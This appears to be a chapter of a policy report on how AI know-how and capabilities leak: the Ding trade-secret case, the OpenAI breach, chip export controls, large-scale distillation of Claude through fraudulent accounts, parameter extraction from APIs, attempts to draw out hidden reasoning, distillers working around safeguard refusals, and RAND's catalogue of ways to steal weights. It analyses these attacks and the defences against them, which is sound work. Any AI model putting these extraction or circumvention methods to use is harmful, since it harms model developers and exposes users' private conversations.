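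In the best-documented theft of AI know-how, Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential company files to his personal cloud account for about a year from May 2022. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* puts the total at more than two thousand pages. The files described Google's own AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Published papers on models mostly leave out this knowledge of how to build and run the machines that train them.

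While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and then founded another, Zhisuan. Zhisuan claimed in a document that it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting Zhisuan in China, he had an intern use his identification card to make it seem he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

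In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding had this knowledge or intent when copying the files. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

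The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000. Business Today reports an additional fine of $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports $2,500. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient.

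Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports. If that is true, the theft helped nobody to build a supercomputer. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for about a year, which suggests that Google's defences at the time were weak. The monitoring that RAND recommends at level 3 is meant to catch this kind of insider.

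### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff about the breach that April but did not inform the public or the FBI. Its executives believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no information about customers or partners had been stolen. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it.

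The hack of OpenAI's messages illustrates how methods can leak while the weights stay safe. The extent of the damage is unclear because nobody has said publicly what the messages contained or whether the hacker passed them on. The belief that the hacker acted alone comes from OpenAI's executives, who had not asked law enforcement to check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, wrote to the board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. Aschenbrenner said it was for leaking other information, and the company denied that his security concerns had played a part. OpenAI could not exclude foreigners to protect its secrets, because federal and California law forbid it to turn people away for their nationality. Its head of security, Matt Knight,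 also said it needed the best people and had to accept some risk.

### How the chip controls work

Computing power is easier to withhold than know-how. A method can leak through an overheard conversation, but accelerators are physical goods, and a frontier model needs many thousands of them. The United States therefore requires companies to get a licence before exporting advanced accelerators to certain places and customers. The controls also cover many chips made abroad, and a controlled chip remains controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

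The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip export controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. New rules in December 2024 added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in accelerators. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, these rules were meant to delay China's advanced AI and hold back its chip industry. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required more checks on the customers of factories that make and package chips for other companies. Without these checks, a Chinese designer could have had such a factory produce the chips it was not allowed to buy.

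By late 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced accelerators to about 40 countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that they also needed one to supply companies anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. But a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes.

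National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give such a company access to more than a set amount of computing power. They must also keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and treat missing information as a warning sign. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the American government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Customers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files monthly reports.

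The same rule formally abolished the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had sorted countries into tiers and included export controls on model weights. The government had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

### What the limit on renting allows

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier cost estimates for training, then together they perform:

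*750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second*

At this speed, training GPT-3 takes 12 days. A frontier model that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations takes about 53 years.

DeepSeek's V3 model lies in between. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, or 2.8 million accelerator-hours at $2 each. A company renting 750 similar chips could complete that run in about five months. The limit therefore allows a company to train a model like V3, but not a frontier model in any useful time. Splitting a large run among several linked data centres would not avoid the limit, because the rule adds their capacity together. A company might stay under the limit by renting smaller amounts at unconnected data centres, but that would suit separate experiments better than one large run.

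The rule also depends on exporters knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company might rent through an intermediary, which the rule forbids but an exporter may not notice. The rule requires a licence rather than imposing an outright ban, and the bureau will consider each application on its merits.

### Evidence on the controls' effect

The total number of smuggled chips is hard to establish because smugglers hide their activity. The most prominent suspected case in 2026 involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. House Democrats have since requested records to find out whether American officials mishandled the investigation, according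 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed's rental business is better evidence about the controls than the unproven suspicion of smuggling, because Chinese companies were using restricted chips without importing them. Figures on Chinese imports would therefore understate the computing power available to these companies.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a developer could do without a lot of hardware, although many people took its models as a sign that the controls had failed. RAND notes that V3 and R1 competed with leading American models on several tests, with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. It attributes this partly to better methods, including distillation, which needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. But DeepSeek also had a lot of hardware. RAND cites an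 outside estimate that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million figure for training, which covers only the final run and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

The processor shortage that delayed Z.ai's releases suggests that the controls have an effect. Business Today reports that Chinese companies are increasingly looking at domestic chips, but Z.ai would have had little reason to wait if it could easily have bought enough good ones. Other causes, such as strong customer demand, might also have contributed to the shortage.

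The November rule is too recent to have shown results, but the forecast that the Chinese developers could fall further behind is based partly on limits on renting computing power.

### Scale as a barrier

Even without secrecy or export controls, few organisations can afford to train a very large model. Shevlane calls this barrier the "compute moat" and discusses scale as a strategy for governing AI. Withholding a model gains a developer more time when only a few companies can afford to train an equivalent than when the model is small enough for students to rebuild. The history of GPT-2 and GPT-3 supports this. Two students rebuilt GPT-2 within about six months, while Meta took almost two years to produce an arguable match for GPT-3.

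But the barrier around any particular model gets lower each year as methods improve. If the cost of matching a model keeps halving at a steady rate, then:

*waiting time = halving time × log₂(cost today ÷ budget)*

The frontier run in the earlier estimates would cost about $700 million today. The table shows how many years it would take to fit various budgets, using the central estimate of eight months for the halving time and both ends of the range.

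| Budget for the run | Halving every 5 months | Every 8 months | Every 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 3.9 years | 6.3 years | 11.0 years |
| $10 million | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 7.2 years |
| $100 million | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |

These figures are rough. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, but experiments and failed runs have made whole projects cost about four times as much as the final run. Including those costs would add 16 months at the central rate. Small groups may also benefit less from new methods than frontier developers do, as Gundlach and colleagues argue.

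A criminal gang with $1 million would therefore have to wait several years before it could afford to train a model as capable as today's best, even if it could recruit the engineers. Export controls add little to this delay, because a gang in an unrestricted country can rent as many chips as it can pay for. But the gang has no reason to wait that long when it can download open-weight models, which have recently matched closed ones within months. The cost of computing power keeps such a model out of the gang's reach only as long as every developer able to train one withholds the weights.

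A state that is subject to the controls and has no large technology companies may find hardware harder to get than money. A few hundred smuggled accelerators would be enough to train a model like GPT-3, but a frontier training run needs roughly 100,000, which would be much harder to acquire and power unnoticed.

China has the engineers, the money and a domestic chip industry, and its companies already train models that lag the American frontier by months rather than years. Unless those companies would otherwise have taken the lead, export controls have so far set them back by no more than that lag. The controls could matter more as frontier models grow. RAND reports that each year the computing power used to train these models has increased about fivefold, and better methods have made that computing power about three times as effective. A Chinese developer whose chip supply grew more slowly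 could keep up only by improving its methods faster than its American rivals or by training on their models' outputs, which is called distillation.

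## Copying a model by training on its answers

A developer with too few accelerators to match a frontier model can buy answers from that model and train its own model on them. In this process, called distillation, the "teacher" model supplies the answers and the "student" model learns from them. Large developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The disputes of 2026 are about distilling a competitor's model without permission. Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing models.

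### How the student learns

The student's developer first writes prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as repairing software, and sends them to the teacher through the API. It discards wrong or badly written answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. As in ordinary training, the program adjusts the student's weights to make each next token more probable, in this case the token the teacher wrote. The program is trying to minimise a quantity called the loss:

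*loss from text = −Σ ln q(token the teacher wrote)*

Here *q* is the student's probability for a token, and the sum runs over every token in the answers. A developer that can also see the teacher's probabilities for all the tokens it might have written can use a more informative loss:

*loss from probabilities = −Σ Σ p(v) × ln q(v)*

In this version *p(v)* is the teacher's probability for token *v*, and the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second loss is 0.89. The first is 0.69, 1.20 or 1.61, depending on which token the teacher writes, but it also averages 0.89 over many answers. A developer that sees only text is therefore training towards the same target, but needs more answers to reach it.

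APIs for closed models generally return only the text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Few customers need the full list of probabilities, which would contain tens of thousands of numbers for every token written, and providing it would make each request more useful to someone training a copy. Even then, the full list is awkward to use unless both models divide text into the same tokens.

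A teacher can also supply grades and practice problems. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had its Claude models grade answers against a set of criteria. A student can then learn by trial and error, with the grades as its reward. Other requests had Claude write tens of thousands of problems.

Distillation can be useful even on a small scale. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 10,750 examples in two languages, which they made by selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them. A former Alibaba engineer told The Straits Times that the method appeals to teams because they pay once for the answer to a difficult question and can then train on it repeatedly.

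### Recovering the parameters themselves

Parameter extraction is an attempt to copy the teacher's weights instead of its abilities. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in API charges.

The attack relied on the shape of a model's last layer, which turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Babbage computed about 50,000 scores from only 2,048 internal numbers, so its lists of scores could vary in only 2,048 independent ways, however many prompts an outsider sent. Counting these ways reveals the model's width, which is the number of internal numbers. Further algebra recovers the layer itself, apart from a change of internal coordinates that doesn't affect the output. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of the larger GPT-3.5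 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000.

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's parameters. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it has about 50,000 × 12,288 parameters, or 0.35 per cent of the total. The method does not extend to the layers beneath, and nobody could run the model without them.

The attack also depended on APIs that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see some of the resulting probabilities. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make this harder, and the paper suggested, among other remedies, preventing customers from combining the two features. Such changes do little harm to honest users, because few had a use for the combination. Similar changes will not stop distillation, because it needs only the text that every customer pays for.

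### What Anthropic alleges

Anthropic made the most detailed accusations of 2026 on 23 February, when it said three Chinese companies had distilled Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. The requests focused on programming, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning.

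Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies gained access through resellers that controlled large pools of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, request metadata and reports from industry partners. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

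A second accusation followed in Anthropic's letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Anthropic claimed that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Freifeld (2026), *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The operators wanted to copy Claude's abilities in software engineering and in carrying out long tasks independently, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

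In September Anthropic published larger figures and accused at least seven Chinese developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Z.ai in June and July. Alibaba's total covers some of the same weeks as the June letter, so adding the two would probably count some exchanges twice. Anthropic also said that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its training systems and research new model designs. This is ordinary use of an assistant, though by a customer barred from using Claude, and it would help Alibaba even if it trained no model on the answers.

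The most obvious defence is to limit how much each account can use the model. The average number of exchanges per account per day shows how well this would work.

| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten-day operation | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
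| Z.ai, ten-day operation | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | 282 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 3,500 | 92 | 469 |

A person who uses a chatbot at work might easily send 26 messages a day, so a daily limit low enough to stop the spring campaign would have blocked many ordinary customers. The two highest rates are more than a person would type, but a programming assistant sends a new request for every step of a task, and some legitimate accounts probably reach several hundred a day. These averages are also correct only if every account stayed open for the whole campaign. If the accounts in the spring campaign lasted only a week each, they averaged 165 exchanges a day while they were active.

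All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model and supports tighter export controls. Outsiders cannot inspect its records. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) pointed out in April that the whole debate had so far relied on disclosures by the companies that said they were victims.

### What a campaign costs

A rough price for the spring campaign follows from its size. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, 28.8 million answers contained 28.8 billion tokens. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) cites a price of $50 per million output tokens for Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. At that price, the answers would cost:

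*28,800 million tokens × $50 per million = $1.44 million*

Longer answers and the charge for reading the prompts would raise the bill, while cheaper models and resellers' discounts would lower it. Training on the answers costs much less than buying them. For a student model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes about 5.5 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula (6 × 32 billion parameters × 28.8 billion tokens). At the speed and price assumed for the training runs above, that takes about 3,800 accelerator-hours and costs less than $8,000.

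Distillation appeals to developers under export controls because the teacher's owner supplies most of the computing. Anthropic argues that distilling on a large scale still requires advanced chips. That is true of trial-and-error training and of the initial training a student needs before it can learn much from a teacher, but fine-tuning on purchased text requires few chips.

Small groups can also afford this method, since 5,000 answers would cost $250 on the same assumptions. But most would be better off downloading an open-weight model.

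### The American government's case

In a White House memorandum dated 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. He named no company. In February, OpenAI had written to the House's China committee that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026).

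On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies judged distillation to be "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They acknowledged that distillation is common in the industry but objected to the scale and secrecy of these campaigns.

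The advisory describes in detail which models each company used. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, and listed GPT-5, Grok 4 and several Claude models, starting with Claude 3.7, among the targets. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of these targets existed, so their answers could have improved only later versions. The GPT-4 models on the list are old enough to have contributed to the originals.

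A similar difficulty affects Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained partly on answers from Fable 5. Fable had been out for only a few weeks when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Anthropic had switched Fable off worldwide for part of that time. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable's answers only in the last stage of training. The agencies also list many older models from which Moonshot allegedly took data over the preceding year.

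The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, judging that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference, without direct evidence that the government had directed anything. China's published policies do encourage distillation. The Straits Times found such encouragement in a January 2026 plan for spreading AI through manufacturing, but no instruction to distil American models.

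### China's replies

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. None of the six companies answered the outlet's questions. Moonshot had earlier told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture and not from distillation, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

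Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. According to an American official, they defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitment. The Straits Times also reports that Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

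Chinese officials could counter the American position by pointing out that American developers also train on material whose owners object. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing these developers, accusing them of training on copyrighted work without permission. The cases differ in that distillers agree to terms of service that forbid distillation, and allegedly use false accounts to do it.

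### Conversations that belong to other people

A distiller needs realistic questions as well as good answers, and the best source of those questions is real customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Infobae puts this at about 300,000 requests in ten days. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from people using its models through certain programming tools. Xiaomi is accused of replaying its users' conversations and programming sessions.

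According to Exame, Anthropic found that the exchanges included sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments. Anthropic said the practice probably broke privacy laws and the developers' own terms. It did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

Distillers can also buy existing conversations. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) mentions purchases of user transcripts from resellers. A reseller that gives customers access to a closed model can keep a copy of every exchange. The customers are real people with varied questions, so their traffic doesn't look like a distillation campaign, and the developer that trains on the transcripts never contacts the teacher. Anthropic's figures count exchanges with Claude, so they don't measure the size of this trade. Looking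 for unusual requests will do little to stop it, but measures against resellers might help.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told The Straits Times that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side has an interest in its answer. Just Security, which favours sanctions, concludes from the scale of the campaigns that the developers find distillation valuable, but says the public evidence does not show how central it is to any of them.

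In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters found the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and skills that the training answers had not covered, the imitating models improved little or not at all. They had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. Starting from a better base model helped more than collecting more answers.

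DeepSeek obtained a more impressive result in 2025 with Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples prepared mainly with R1, the model scored 73 per cent on the mathematics competition. The same model scored 47 per cent when trained by trial and error instead, and R1 itself scored 80 per cent.

Much of the contrast probably arose because the Alibaba model was stronger than the student models used in 2023, and because DeepSeek could train it on R1's complete reasoning. ChatGPT's answers contained little reasoning of that kind. Someone copying a closed model usually cannot see its full reasoning, so DeepSeek's experiment indicates what is possible under favourable conditions.

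It also suggests that the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their importance. The 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February were under 1 per cent of the total across the three companies, but that is almost a fifth of the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment. Well-chosen answers on a narrow subject could noticeably improve a strong student model, though they could not replace the initial training that gives it its general knowledge.

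In the American government's April memorandum, Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he complained that distillers nevertheless get American capabilities at a fraction of the cost. A performance gap between copies and originals is consistent with some Chinese models scoring well on public tests and falling behind on private ones, although models that had trained on the public test questions would show the same pattern.

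The students also can't learn from answers the teacher refuses to give, which The Decoder suggested as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber skills. Anthropic says that Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, gave up because the protections were too hard to overcome, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Filters built to prevent misuse can therefore also keep the most dangerous skills from spreading by distillation. But they do not make the student safe, because its developer can leave the teacher's refusals out of the training data. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack its safeguards.

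The best evidence of how much Chinese developers rely on distillation may come from what happens when it becomes harder. By November 2026 Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on rented chips then threatened to push the release into 2027.

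If that account is right, the safeguards alone had delayed Z.ai by weeks, not years. But the account comes from one anonymous person, and a company short of chips may have several reasons for missing a deadline. The safeguards had not stopped Z.ai's work, since on 23 November it released GLM-5.4, an improvement on an existing model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that efforts against distillation mainly affect the later training of such intermediate releases, while limits on computing power affect the large initial training runs behind flagship models.

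Distillation also keeps a developer behind the teacher model, at least in the skills it copies, because no one can collect the teacher's answers until it is on sale. MiniMax's change of target suggests that collection can begin within a day, but collecting enough answers, training on them and testing the result takes longer. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong warned in their 2024 paper that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

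### Defences at the API

A developer can start by checking who its customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because these were the most common ways to open fraudulent accounts. Students and new companies now have to provide more proof of who they are, and some have few documents to show. The checks don't help against stolen credentials, such as the illegally obtained API keys that ClawBeat mentions, because these belong to customers who have already passed.

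Looking for patterns across accounts is more promising. Tens of thousands of variations on a request to analyse a set of data are suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts that share payment details, even though a single such request is unremarkable. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs from the advisory, such as accounts active around the clock without the pauses of a human user, though a company that runs automated jobs overnight would show the same sign.

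Even an accurate detector would flag many innocent customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 23,750 distillers' accounts and 99,750 others, so about four in five flagged accounts are innocent. The developer can reduce the number of false flags by requiring several signs of distillation, but the detector will then miss more distillers.

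Developers also hide the model's reasoning, showing customers a summary or only the result. The reasoning is especially useful for training because it contains the method as well as the answer. Distillers have responded by trying to get the model to write out its reasoning. In its February report, Anthropic described requests for Claude to reconstruct the steps behind a finished answer. These need not be the steps the model actually used, as long as they lead a student model to the right result. According to Lin, OpenAI says it disrupted a similar effort and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot.

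Hiding the reasoning makes it harder for customers, such as doctors or auditors, to check how the model reached a conclusion, and for outside researchers to study the model. In October Anthropic went further and restricted customers from changing earlier parts of a conversation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. This also limits programmers who edit a conversation for honest reasons, such as removing a mistake.

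The most disputed proposal in the September advisory is to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The agencies suggest that a provider could shorten the model's reasoning, vary its style or switch the account to a weaker model. A distiller who was told would know to move elsewhere. The agencies also recommend that providers tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model has changed, which requires providers to know who those people are.

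The Next Web objects that every customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out. With the detector above, almost 100,000 customers would be affected. A customer whose account is closed can appeal or go to a competitor, but a hospital or engineering firm that unknowingly receives worse answers may act on them. SecureWorld adds that now the practice is public, any heavy user may reasonably wonder whether they are being given worse answers.

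Milder alterations may also achieve little, because a student model can still learn from a correct answer that is reached differently or written in an odd style. Alterations that do more harm to the student also do more harm to any customer who receives them by mistake. Providers could instead add controlled random noise to the model's output, a technique known as differential privacy, but Help Net Security notes that stronger protection makes the model less accurate and useful.

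A provider could prevent distillation by taking its model off the market, but legitimate users would lose access too. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries might deploy them. Anthropic then disabled both models worldwide, according to Freifeld.

### Shared intelligence and sanctions

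A campaign that spreads its requests across several providers may look harmless to each of them. Anthropic therefore shares technical signs of distillation with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. American developers can exchange such information through the Frontier Model Forum, but fear of competition law has limited how much they do so. Just Security argues that sharing narrow security information would probably be lawful, and that a clear statement from the government would reassure the companies' lawyers. The government issued such a statement for cybersecurity in 2014. How narrow the exchange is also matters to honest customers, because information about suspicious accounts can include information about innocent ones.

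Existing export controls are poorly suited to distillation, because the weights never leave the developer's machines. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told Fortune (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026, after which the bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. It would give the government 180 days to identify the companies that distil American models without permission and the networks that supply them with accounts. The government would publish a list of offenders and decide whether to place them on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. The president could also choose to freeze their assets in the United States. According to Just Security, this discretion is useful because a threat that the president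 can withdraw gives a company a reason to stop.

So far the government has made more threats than it has carried out. Bessent's threat of sanctions in July also covered the Entity List, but by mid-October the government had not added any company to it for distillation, according to Zhou. In June Freifeld reported that the Commerce Department had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, even though an interagency committee had found that the company was a national security risk.

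Sanctions would also burden American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to the listed developers, and businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models might need permission to keep dealing with those models' developers. Sanctions would also affect Chinese developers unevenly. A research institute cited by Just Security argues that abilities copied by a few Chinese developers spread to the rest through published methods and open weights. Sanctions on Moonshot could make its next campaign harder or more expensive, but other developers could keep training their models with Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

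## Stealing the weights by state intrusion

An intruder who copies a model's weights gets the original, including skills that the developer's filters keep out of customers' answers. Distillation produces only an imitation, and it can't begin until the model is on sale. An intruder can steal the weights as soon as training ends, so theft is a risk even for models that distillers can't access because the developer decided not to sell them widely, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

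In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that stealing a model saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more, because published training costs leave out talent and infrastructure. He thought that stolen weights might advance a state by years. That seems plausible for a state that cannot train a strong model. China's developers are only months behind, so a single stolen model would gain them less time. But they could also use it to train their own models, drawing on its full probabilities and hidden reasoning, and nobody could stop them by closing their accounts.

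### How RAND compiled its list of attacks

RAND's 2024 study is still the most thorough public analysis of how such a theft might happen. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They also searched academic papers, official documents and news reports for attacks on other kinds of computer system.

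From this, RAND compiled 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found evidence that somebody had used it successfully. Without such evidence, it included the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several said they knew of real cases that were not public. It left out attacks that damage or misuse a model without helping to steal it, such as tampering with its training data. The precedents below come from RAND's collection.

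| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | Precedent outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to take control of a computer | Spies infected the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Steals or guesses passwords and keys, or tricks people into giving them up | Attackers used deceptive emails to gain control of part of Ukraine's power grid in 2015 |
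| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that decides who may log in | Forged certificates from the Dutch firm DigiNotar exposed hundreds of thousands of Iranians' Google accounts in 2011 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a poorly guarded copy or entrance | A Heathrow Airport employee dropped a USB stick containing the airport's security plans in the street in 2017 |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploits AI software, or works out the model from its answers | Repeated queries could reveal the secret key of an algorithm that identified mobile phones |
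| Hard-to-get access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that have no outside connection | The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine from the office below the embassy |
| Physical access | 7 | Reaches the machines in person | Intruders posing as night cleaners bugged computers at a Japanese bank's London office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampers with something the target buys or uses | Thieves got into the American retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning contractor |
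| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, deceives or threatens people | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade |

Most of the list would apply to any organisation with a valuable secret. Each category can offer a separate way in, so a developer that spends heavily on fixing software flaws is no safer from an employee who takes a bribe.

### From amateurs to leading states

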